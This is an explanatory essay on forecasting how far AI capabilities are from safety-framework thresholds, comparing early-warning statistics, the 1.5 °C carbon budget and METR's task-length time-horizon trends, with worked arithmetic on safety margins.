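# Forecasting the distance to AI capability thresholds, and safety margins below them

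## Why generic early-warning indicators cannot detect a chosen cutoff, and what can warn instead

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator has decided that stronger safeguards are due. Developers test new models for abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and compare the results with the threshold. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies committed to setting thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could define by what a model can do or in other ways (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). Most of the large developers have since published safety frameworks based on capability thresholds.

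OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two levels for cyberattack ability. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have tighter security and protection against misuse in place before it releases the model. A model reaches the Critical level if, among other possibilities, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them with no human help. The 2025 text then required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level in September 2026, as it announced in *Path to Astra*.

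Safeguards take time to build, so a developer needs to know that a threshold is near before a model reaches it. Ecologists and climate scientists face a seemingly similar problem, and they have developed statistical warning signs that don't require detailed knowledge of the system. But those signs depend on the system's behavior changing as it nears a tipping point, and it need not change near a capability threshold, which is a cutoff that people choose.

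### Critical slowing down

A tipping point is a value of a slowly changing condition at which a system's stable state disappears and the system moves to another one. For example, a lake that takes in more and more nutrients can turn from clear to full of algae. Before some tipping points, the system recovers ever more slowly from small disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down.

The standard model has one variable, x, the system's deviation from its resting state:

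dx = λx dt + σ dW

The first term pulls the system back towards rest. Its strength is λ, which is negative as long as the state is stable. The second term adds random shocks of typical size σ (dW is a small random step). After a single shock the deviation shrinks as exp(λt), so recovery takes a time of about 1/|λ|. As the tipping point nears, λ rises towards zero and the pull weakens. Nobody observes λ directly, but it leaves traces in the fluctuations:

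variance = σ²/(2|λ|)

autocorrelation at lag Δt = exp(λΔt)

Autocorrelation is the correlation between the system's state now and its state a time Δt later. Variance and autocorrelation both rise as λ approaches zero. If λ goes from −1 to −0.1 and the shocks stay the same size, the variance rises from 0.5σ² to 5σ², and the autocorrelation at a lag of one time unit rises from 0.37 to 0.90. A rise in both is some reason to think that the system is losing stability.

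These indicators also need long records. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) applied these formulas to about 150 years of sea-surface temperatures and estimated that the circulation would collapse around 2057 if emissions continued unchecked. In their fitted model, the rise in variance is detectable in a 50-year window of monthly data only after the system has covered more than half the distance to its tipping point. Detecting the rise in autocorrelation at that stage would take about 75 years of data. *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2023) disputes other evidence of this type, attributing apparent warning signals in ocean salinity records to the growing number of observations.

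More data would not fix every failure of these indicators. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews systems that collapse suddenly without slowing down first, including a population model in which variance falls as the collapse approaches. It also reviews a false alarm, a grazing model in which variance and autocorrelation both rise although the population changes smoothly and has no tipping point. *Illusions of Criticality* (Troude, Lera and colleagues, 2024) describes a broad class of false alarms in which stable systems whose parts influence one another unequally can show the full set of signals while far from any tipping point.

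*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) studied ten honey bee hives in northern Italy. Five had heavy mite infestations and eventually collapsed; beekeepers treated the other five, which survived. Models of bee colonies have the kind of tipping point to which the theory applies. The study measured how well trends in hive temperature separated the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Variance scored 0.32 on daily averages and 0.53 on readings taken every 20 minutes, while autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. A falling average temperature, the simplest measure, did best, with 0.57 and 0.66. Ten hives are too few to estimate these scores precisely, but simulations also gave poor warning. One-year records showed no lasting significant signal, and even in much longer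 records the signal took about 1,600 days to appear.

### Why a chosen line produces no signal

With a capability threshold the trouble starts earlier, because there may be no loss of stability to detect. Let the resting level in the model rise over time, as AI test scores do, and call it m(t):

dx = λ(x − m(t)) dt + σ dW

When the trend m(t) passes a regulator's chosen cutoff c, λ does not change, because c does not appear in the equation. The variance around the trend therefore remains σ²/(2|λ|), and the autocorrelation remains exp(λΔt). The same would be true of a cutoff at 2c, so no statistic of the fluctuations gives a reason to choose one cutoff over the other.

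The model's assumptions also favor the indicators. A series of AI test scores usually comes from a few dozen different AI models released at irregular intervals. It doesn't track a single system recovering from a disturbance, so it is not clear what λ would measure.

A capability threshold can be called a normative cutoff, meaning a line set by a judgment about acceptable risk, where the system's behaviour need not change. Koessler and colleagues class such thresholds among risk acceptance criteria, the conditions under which an organisation is willing to take a risk. In aviation, for example, US rules say that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators chose that figure, although nothing changes in an aircraft at that probability. To choose one for AI, they would have to decide how to weigh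 harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count and how to handle uncertainty. OpenAI's thresholds involve a similar judgment. The company built them around "severe harm", by which it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it describes this as a deliberately high bar.

People can also move a chosen cutoff. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (August 2026) that OpenAI was revising its framework after a model had come close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. A revision can change which safeguards are required without changing what the model can do.

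A cutoff can have a real-world basis without showing up in a model's test scores. OpenAI put its High level where a bottleneck for attackers disappears, and real-world harm could well jump at that point. But the jump would occur among attackers and their targets, so fluctuations in the model's test scores would not reflect it. AI that speeds up AI research is a harder case, because a feedback loop could change the dynamics of progress itself, and a sharp change of that kind might in principle have precursors. Even then, the level at which safeguards are due would still be a choice. OpenAI's 2025 text puts one version of its Critical level at progress five times as fast as in 2024, and the feedback loop gives no reason to pick five over another number.

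### Abilities that appear abruptly

The argument so far assumes that ability grows smoothly. Some abilities seem to arrive all at once, but this is partly because of how tests are scored. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) cites an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that apparently sudden abilities are partly an artifact of discontinuous metrics. For example, if a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only when all ten are right, a gradual improvement from 80% to 99% reliability per step makes the score jump from 11% to 90%.

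Some changes in training are abrupt, however, and at least one kind has a precursor. In "grokking", a small neural network memorises its training examples and only much later, suddenly, learns the general rule. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, trained small networks on two tasks: turning short commands into sequences of actions, and tracking the depth of nested parentheses. At intervals, Xu trained a copy of the network on one batch of data and then another, repeated this in the opposite order, and measured how far apart the two results were. The difference rose before the sudden improvement in all 15 parentheses runs that generalised, and in 11 of the 12 command runs that did. When Xu suppressed the relevant part of the training updates, the improvement came late or not at all, so the signal seems to be more than a coincidence.

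These networks had at most about 1.5 million parameters, and whether anything similar works in the largest models is an open question. Suppose it does, and the precursor rises before a model's score on a dangerous task jumps from 20 to 60. If the threshold is 50, the developer gets a useful warning, but only because the threshold happens to fall within the jump. If the threshold is 70, the jump ends below it, and the score may later rise gradually from 60 to 70 with no precursor. The precursor only warns of the jump, so the developer still has to find out where the threshold lies relative to it.

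### Measuring the distance instead

A developer can measure the ability itself and estimate how far it is from the threshold. This distance to threshold can be a gap in test units or the expected time until the ability reaches it.

Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements to estimate when a model will reach a given level. If the measured quantity grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time, a model at a quarter of the threshold is two doublings away. That is eight months if the doubling time is four months, and fourteen if it is seven. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has measured doubling times for the length of the tasks that models can complete. Extrapolation assumes that growth will continue as before and that the test still tracks the ability of concern. The second assumption is weaker near a threshold, where it matters most. *Frontier Capability Assessments*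 (2025), an account by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, of its members' practices, reports that extrapolating from test scores to real-world danger is less reliable there, because a small gain in score may correspond to a meaningful step towards the threshold. Many developers therefore also run a full assessment after a preset amount of improvement or time, however distant the threshold seems.

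A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the ability of concern does. During training, developers can track how well a model predicts the next word in scientific texts, long before the model is worth testing on laboratory problems. They can also give partial credit for the steps of a difficult task, which would reveal the gradual progress in the ten-step example above. A lagging indicator changes only after the ability does. OpenAI uses both in its threshold for AI research. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, and the lagging indicator is the fivefold acceleration itself, sustained for several months. By the time anyone could confirm the lagging indicator, the acceleration to be prevented would have been under way for months. But a leading indicator is useful only to the extent that it predicts the later ability, and the Frontier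 Model Forum acknowledges that developers cannot yet reliably predict what a given gain on a benchmark will mean in the real world. The Forum treats a departure from the usual pattern as a reason to investigate further.

A safety margin, or buffer, is a deliberate gap between the level that triggers action and the threshold itself. Developers often implement it by setting an alert threshold below the capability threshold and starting closer assessment when a test score reaches it. The margin allows for late or wrong tests without predicting anything, and its size follows from how late and how wrong they may be.

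### How large the margin must be

If a developer tests at fixed intervals, the worst case is that a model scores just under the alert level on one test and the developer learns only at the next test that ability has passed it. Ability grows throughout that interval and keeps growing while the developer assesses the model and installs safeguards. By the time the safeguards are in place, measured ability may exceed the alert level by the growth rate multiplied by the sum of the testing interval and the time spent on assessment and installation.

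Measured ability can also fall short of the real thing. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time that testers use to bring out a model's best performance, and the elicitation gap is the difference between what they brought out and what someone could bring out later. The Frontier Model Forum advises leaving room for this, because users often find better techniques within months of a release. Between 2023 and 2025 Anthropic had a buffer in its safety policy that was partly meant to cover the same gap. Ordinary measurement error comes on top. If real ability is to stay below the threshold until the safeguards work, then:

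threshold − alert level ≥ growth rate × (testing interval + time to install safeguards) + elicitation gap + measurement error

All terms must be in the same unit. Doublings are convenient for exponential growth, and the growth rate is then one divided by the doubling time. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer tests every 3 months and needs 6 months to assess a model and install safeguards, and the elicitation gap and measurement error are one doubling each.

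| | Doubling time of 4 months | Doubling time of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth during 9 months | 2.25 doublings | 1.29 doublings |
| Elicitation gap | 1 doubling | 1 doubling |
| Measurement error | 1 doubling | 1 doubling |
| Margin required | 4.25 doublings | about 3.3 doublings |
| Alert level | about 1/19 of the threshold | about 1/10 of the threshold |

If the threshold were the ability to complete a project that takes a person 190 hours, the alert would have to go off at about 10 hours in the first case and about 19 in the second.

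Such wide margins can make a developer act too early. With a doubling time of four months, a model at 1/19 of the threshold is 17 months away from it if the test is accurate, and the developer needs only six of those months. It will spend the other 11 protecting a model that doesn't yet require it, or justifying the early alarm. Random measurement error can go in either direction, but the elicitation gap nearly always makes a model look weaker than it is. The argument that the two are unlikely to reach their worst values together is therefore a reasonable case for allowing less margin for random error, but a weaker one for allowing less for the elicitation gap.

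Shortening the wait is usually the easier way to narrow the margin. Testing monthly instead of quarterly would reduce the margin in the first case from 4.25 doublings to 3.75 and raise the alert level to about 1/13 of the threshold. Having safeguards ready beforehand narrows the margin much more. With no installation time, it falls to 2.75 doublings and the alert level rises to about 1/7. The Frontier Model Forum mentions a version of this, in which a developer deploys safeguards strong enough for the whole range of plausible test results and continues detailed assessment during a limited release.

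The growth rate in the formula is itself a forecast, so a margin cannot fully replace extrapolation. Suppose the developer sets its alert for a doubling time of seven months, and ability then starts to double every four. In the worst case, the model crosses the threshold nearly four months before the safeguards are ready, and its ability has reached almost twice the threshold by the time they are.

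## The 1.5 °C limit: forecasting distance with a carbon budget

Climate policy also has a chosen cutoff, and scientists have been forecasting the distance to it for more than a decade. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold global warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. They negotiated the 1.5 °C limit after small island states pressed for one stricter than 2 °C, and did not derive it from a tipping point. Some parts of the climate system may have tipping points near that level, and critical slowing down might give warning of those. Climate scientists forecast the distance to 1.5 °C by estimating the remaining carbon budget, which is the amount of CO2 the world can still emit before warming reaches the limit.

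### How the budget works

The warming that CO2 causes is nearly proportional to all the CO2 that people have ever emitted, regardless of when they emitted it. Two effects roughly cancel out. Each extra tonne in the air traps a little less heat than the one before, but as emissions accumulate, the land and oceans absorb a smaller share of them. The relation is therefore close to a straight line, and scientists can convert a remaining amount of warming into a remaining amount of CO2:

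remaining budget = (limit − warming so far − future non-CO2 warming − warming after emissions stop) / warming per tonne − unmodelled feedbacks

Non-CO2 warming comes partly from methane and nitrous oxide. Sulphur pollution cools the planet, so reducing it also adds warming. Warming after emissions stop is a delayed response to past CO2. Its central estimate is about zero, so it adds nothing to the sum, but the actual value could be positive or negative. The last term covers processes that the other terms miss, such as the release of carbon from thawing permafrost.

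Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, worked this out for the start of 2026. They update the estimates of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, every year. Human-caused warming averaged 1.24 °C over 2016–2025, they expect another 0.10 °C from sources other than CO2, and they put the warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 at 0.45 °C:

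1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 = 0.16 °C

0.16 / 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 360 billion tonnes

A ten-year average is centred on the middle of the decade, so this is the budget from about the end of 2020. The world emitted 213 billion tonnes over the next five years, and feedbacks use up another 7 billion. With these rounded figures, just under 140 billion tonnes remain, while the published figure is 130 billion. At the 2025 rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, the published budget would last a little over three years, until early 2029.

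With a budget of 130 billion tonnes, the chance of staying below the limit is 50%. A government that wants better odds has to accept a smaller budget.

| Chance of staying below 1.5 °C | Budget from the start of 2026 (billion tonnes) | Years at 2025 emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 340 | 8.1 |
| 33% | 210 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 130 | 3.1 |
| 67% | 80 | 1.9 |
| 83% | 30 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.2 |

Choosing 83% over 50% gives a safety margin of 100 billion tonnes, or about 2.4 years of emissions. That margin covers only uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to CO2. The estimates also assume that between 2020 and 2050 the world will cut methane emissions by about half, nitrous oxide by a fifth and sulphur dioxide by four fifths. Depending on the size of these cuts, the budget could be around 200 billion tonnes higher or lower, which is more than the central estimate itself. When Forster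 and colleagues include the remaining uncertainties, the budget for a high chance of staying below 1.5 °C is negative, meaning that past emissions may already have committed the world to passing that limit.

### How the forecasts have held up

In its 2018 special report, *Global Warming of 1.5 °C*, the IPCC judged that warming would likely reach the limit between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the same rate. Forster and colleagues now expect warming to reach the limit around 2030. Human-caused warming stood at 1.37 °C in 2025 and was rising by 0.27 °C per decade, so the remaining 0.13 °C would take about five years. That is at the early end of the IPCC's range, about a decade before its midpoint.

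Most of that shift comes from corrections to past estimates rather than from anything unexpected after 2017. The 2018 report put human-caused warming at 1.0 °C in 2017 and its rate at 0.2 °C per decade, which gives a crossing around 2042. With newer data and methods, Forster and colleagues recalculated the 2017 level as 1.12 °C, which alone moves the date to 2036. They also recalculated the rate for 2010–2019 as 0.26 °C per decade, and with both corrections the date is about 2032. The corrections therefore account for about ten of the twelve years between 2042 and 2030. Part of this is rounding, since the IPCC gave both figures to one decimal place.

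The budgets have moved both up and down. The table compares the 50% budgets in the IPCC's 2014 synthesis report, its 2018 special report and its 2021 assessment with the latest budget. The fourth column shows how much of the previous budget would have remained if emissions had been the only change.

| Estimate | Counted from | Budget (billion tonnes) | Left from the previous budget | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
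| IPCC, 2014 | 2011 | 550 | | |
| IPCC, 2018 | 2018 | 580 | about 260 | about +320 |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2020 | 500 | about 500 | about 0 |
| Forster and colleagues, 2026 | 2026 | 130 | about 250 | about −120 |

The world emitted about 290 billion tonnes between the first two starting dates, yet the budget grew because the IPCC had improved its methods. The 2018 report also gave an alternative figure of 770 billion tonnes, based on a temperature average that combines air temperatures over land with water temperatures at sea. The choice between two reasonable temperature averages therefore changed the budget by more than four years of emissions.

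The remaining carbon budget has fallen by about 370 billion tonnes since the 2021 assessment, and emissions account for some 250 billion of that. Forster and colleagues attribute around 100 billion to updated models, in which losing the cooling effect of air pollution matters more. A newer set of emissions scenarios lowered the budget by about 10 billion, and unexpectedly warm recent years lowered it by a few tens of billions. About a third of the decline therefore came from better estimates rather than from emissions.

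Revisions can also offset a entire year of emissions in the budget estimate. The budget was 130 billion tonnes at the start of both 2025 and 2026, although the world emitted 42 billion tonnes in between. According to Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory*, estimated warming had risen less than expected, which largely offset the emissions. This was partly because a new version of one temperature dataset slightly lowered past warming. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, lowering estimated warming by 0.01 °C adds about 22 billion tonnes to the budget, or about half a year of emissions.

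An error of this kind matters more as the limit gets closer. If the estimate of warming so far is wrong by 0.05 °C, the budget is wrong by about 110 billion tonnes. That is nearly all that remains for 1.5 °C, but only about a tenth of the 1,050 billion tonnes that remain for 2 °C.

Estimates made in the same year also differ. In November 2026, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* put the budget at 150 billion tonnes, or less than four years of emissions. By then the world had emitted nearly 40 billion of the 130 billion tonnes in Forster and colleagues' budget, so the two estimates were about 60 billion tonnes apart. That is more than a year of emissions, a large difference when only two to four years remain, but it makes little difference to the practical conclusion. The Global Carbon Project had already concluded from its budget of the year before that four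 years was too little time to decarbonise the world's energy system and that a breach seemed inevitable.

### Why one hot year does not count as the crossing

By annual average, the world already passed 1.5 °C of warming in 2024, though 2025 fell below that level again. Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026) reports that the EU's Copernicus climate service expects the average for 2026 to exceed 1.5 °C, as well as the average for the four years from 2023 to 2026.

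Global temperature varies from year to year with natural fluctuations, especially El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that raises temperatures worldwide. Climate Change Tracker's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* puts human-caused warming in 2024 at 1.36 °C and attributes the warming above that level to El Niño and an unusually warm North Atlantic. The Paris Agreement concerns long-term warming, but it does not specify how to measure current warming or how to decide that the world has reached a given level.

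The IPCC's 2021 assessment filled the gap by defining the crossing as the midpoint of the first 20-year period that is on average more than 1.5 °C warmer than 1850–1900. Averaging over 20 years filters out El Niño but makes the measure a lagging indicator, so a crossing in 2030 could not be confirmed until around 2040.

To avoid the wait, Forster and colleagues estimate human-caused warming directly, using climate models and emissions records to separate it from natural fluctuations. They report it both as an average over the past ten years, 1.24 °C, and as a value for the latest year, 1.37 °C. The distance to the limit is 0.26 °C by the first measure and 0.13 °C by the second. The two figures are consistent, because a ten-year average lags the current level by about five years and the world warms by about 0.13 °C in that time. But someone who mistook the ten-year average for the current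 level would think the limit was twice as far away as it is.

### The margin in the planetary boundaries framework

The Paris limit has no fixed margin below it, though governments can create one by choosing a carbon budget with better odds of meeting the limit. Johan Rockström and colleagues built a margin into the limits they proposed in *Planetary Boundaries* (2009), which covered nine global processes, including climate change, biodiversity loss and freshwater use. For most of these, they chose a measurable quantity, estimated the range of values in which serious damage might begin (the "zone of uncertainty"), and set the boundary at the cautious end of that range.

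For climate change they used the concentration of CO2 in the air, alongside a measure of the extra heat the planet absorbs. Evidence from the distant past suggested that the Earth had been largely free of ice until CO2 fell below 450 parts per million (ppm), give or take 100. They therefore set the zone at 350 to 550 ppm, with the boundary at its lower end. In a 2015 revision, Will Steffen and colleagues lowered the upper, dangerous end to 450 ppm but left the boundary at 350, and Katherine Richardson and colleagues kept both values in 2023.

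Concentrations passed 350 ppm in the late 1980s, two decades before anyone proposed the boundary. The Global Carbon Project expects them to average 427.7 ppm in 2026, more than three quarters of the way through the narrower zone. They have risen by about 2.6 ppm a year since 2019, according to Forster and colleagues' figures, and at that pace they would reach 450 ppm around 2035.

Steffen and colleagues left a gap between the boundary and the danger because nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, and because society needs time to react to warning signs. But only the uncertainty determined the size of the gap. At the present rate of increase, CO2 would take almost 40 years to rise by the gap's 100 ppm. That may or may not be enough time to change the world's energy supply, and the framework contains no calculation of how long the change would take.

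Critics objected that placing the boundaries is a value judgment presented as science. Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research centre in California, argued in 2012 that six of the nine processes have no global tipping point. They considered any limit on those six arbitrary and said people should instead weigh the damage and benefits of, for example, converting more land to farming.

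Rockström and colleagues had conceded part of this in the original paper. They distinguished thresholds, which are properties of the Earth, from boundaries, which people set, and wrote that choosing a safe distance involves normative judgments about risk. They never claimed that every process has a global tipping point. They hold that scientists can estimate where the risk begins to rise, and that precaution is a good reason to stop at the near end of the estimated range.

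This is a reasonable defence of the 350 ppm boundary, because someone who wants to take more risk can accept the zone and choose a higher number within it. But the zone also depends on Rockström and colleagues' value judgment that the stable conditions of the past 11,700 years are the state worth preserving. Someone willing to accept a larger departure from those conditions would start the zone higher.

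### What made the forecast workable

The forecasts of the 1.5 °C crossing have been useful despite their revisions. The 2018 window still contains the current best estimate, and even its earliest date gave governments 12 years' notice. One reason the forecasts have been useful is that the limit and the measurements concern the same physical quantity, so once researchers agree on how to average temperature readings, they don't have to guess what those readings imply for the Paris limit. They can also reanalyze old records with better methods, as Forster and colleagues did for 2017, to separate corrections from real changes in the climate.

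The near-linear relation between emissions and warming also helps, because a forecaster needs only one slope and a running total of emissions, without having to predict the year in which each tonne will be emitted. The slope is uncertain, as the spread of budgets in the first table shows, but there is no sign that it will change abruptly just before 1.5 °C.

Finally, emissions change slowly. They grew by an average of 0.3% a year over the past decade, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). Even in 2026, when war closed the Strait of Hormuz and caused an oil shock, the projected fall in fossil emissions was only about 0.4%. If annual emissions were 10% higher than Forster and colleagues assumed, the budget would run out three or four months sooner. An error of 0.01 °C in the estimate of past warming would shift the date by more than that.

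## METR's time horizons: extrapolating a trend in task length

An AI test usually lasts only a few years before models solve nearly all of it, and scores on its replacement aren't comparable. In March 2025, METR proposed a scale meant to last longer. It rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, so tasks that take a few seconds and tasks that take many hours fit on the same scale. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed with a given probability, usually 50%.

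### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. One task of about an hour is writing a script that converts data from one format to another, and one eight-hour task is making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. METR timed skilled people on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks, it used researchers' estimates instead.

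Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. To each model's results, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success on a task of length t, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. At t = h the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

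80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The 80% horizon was about a quarter as long, so the model's β was about 1. On the same curve, it would complete about one in five four-hour tasks.

Tasks of equal length can differ a lot in difficulty, so a different selection of tasks would have produced a different horizon. To estimate how different, METR draws a random sample of task families (groups of similar tasks), then of tasks within those families, then of attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. For a single model, this interval often extends by a factor of two in each direction. But a selection with too many easy tasks makes all the models look better together, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope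 of the trend more than any one model's horizon.

### The March 2025 trend and the January 2026 revision

Between GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, the 50% horizon of the leading models doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 213 days. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the 50% trend to 167 hours, a month of human work, because a model with that horizon seemed likely to transform society and might have catastrophic abilities. Their central estimate for its arrival was late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031.

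That interval covered only noise in the past data. METR wrote that most of its uncertainty was about whether the tasks resembled real work and whether the growth rate would change. There was already some evidence of a change, since horizons had doubled every 104 days among 2024 models. If that pace held, METR expected the one-month model around 2027 or early 2028, but it had only six models from 2024 and 2025 and gave the faster trend much less weight.

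In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and dropped or repaired others that were confusing or easy to cheat on. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the trend since 2024. The estimate for the trend since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused its old results for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them.

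The two comparisons covered mostly the same models and differed mainly in their tasks. The estimated time horizon of the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones makes the trend line steeper. A developer with an alert threshold of three hours would have recorded GPT-5 as safely below it in 2025, then learned in January that the model had already been above it.

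### How the forecasts turned out

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Suppose a developer had wanted to know then when a model would reach 16 hours, or two working days. The distance is:

log₂(16/5) = 1.68 doublings

The wait is about 12 months, until November 2026, with a doubling time of seven months, and about 7 months, until June 2026, with a doubling time of four months. METR published its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives that result as at least 16 hours. The slower forecast was too late by half a year, and the faster one by at least a month.

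The starting point was uncertain too. METR's revised interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 2.8 to 12.2 hours, which puts 16 hours anywhere from 0.4 to 2.5 doublings away. Even if the doubling time were known to be exactly four months, the wait could be anywhere from two to ten months. Uncertainty about the starting point matters less for distant targets. In an example from Kwa and colleagues with a target eight doublings away, a doubling time twice as long delays the date by 4.8 years, while a starting horizon half as long delays it by only 0.6 years. At 1.68 doublings, the two delays are of similar size. As with the carbon budget, uncertainty about the present level starts to dominate as the threshold gets close, which is when a forecast is most needed.

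GPT-5, released in August 2025, was an early test of the published trend. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February, the seven-month doubling time predicts about 100 minutes and the 104-day doubling time about 175. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported at the time that GPT-5 reached 137 minutes, between the two predictions. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for a much bigger jump, to perhaps eight hours by then. Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025 and concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

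The January revision undid part of that conclusion. On the new suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a time horizon of 60 minutes and GPT-5 has one of 214 minutes, so the doubling time calculated from the two models falls from 135 days to 89. Forecasters who had scored themselves against the original estimates had relied on provisional figures.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published predictions for the year. Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra had added some in case growth had sped up. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities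 (again)*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

The two guesses are close to what different versions of METR's trend would have predicted from Opus 4.5's five hours.

| Doubling time | Data behind it | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 212 days | Original suite, models since 2019 | about 19 hours |
| 131 days | Revised suite, models since 2023 | about 42 hours |
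| 89 days | Revised suite, models since 2024 | about 116 hours |

Cotra's 80th percentile forecast corresponded to the revised trend since 2023, which METR published two weeks later. The March guess was closer to the steeper trend since 2024.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new METR measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. If the horizon is therefore roughly 40 hours, the January forecast was too low, but the miss was tolerable because the outcome was near the top of the forecast's range. The March guess looks too high, although the year isn't over and METR used different tasks for the new measurements.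 Cotra seems to have adjusted too far in response to Opus 4.6's 12-hour result, despite having warned against taking it literally.

METR's own forecast of March 2025 looks less likely to hold. A month of work is about two doublings up from 40 hours, which would take until mid-2027 at the current pace and until early 2028 even at the old one. Growth would have to slow to about one doubling a year for the one-month model to arrive within the original 80% interval. Kwa and colleagues were right about the direction of the error, however. They thought that more training on long sequences of actions would probably speed up growth, and that AI would shorten the path to one month by automating AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined whether that had begun at one company.

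*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, made the opposite prediction. It described the new pace as tenfold growth a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable results) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The pace had not slowed by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, but the forecast runs through 2027.

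### How the suite ran out of long tasks

To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks near that length, including some that the model fails. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) noted that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less and that the best models could complete many of them. The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks and used estimates for the others. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

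METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon was 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at a doubling time of four months. By Cotra's count, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures on long tasks, the data barely constrain the upper end of the estimate, so the result depends on how the curve is fitted.

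In March 2026 METR tested how much those choices mattered. It had just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty on β that made all the curves too flat. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

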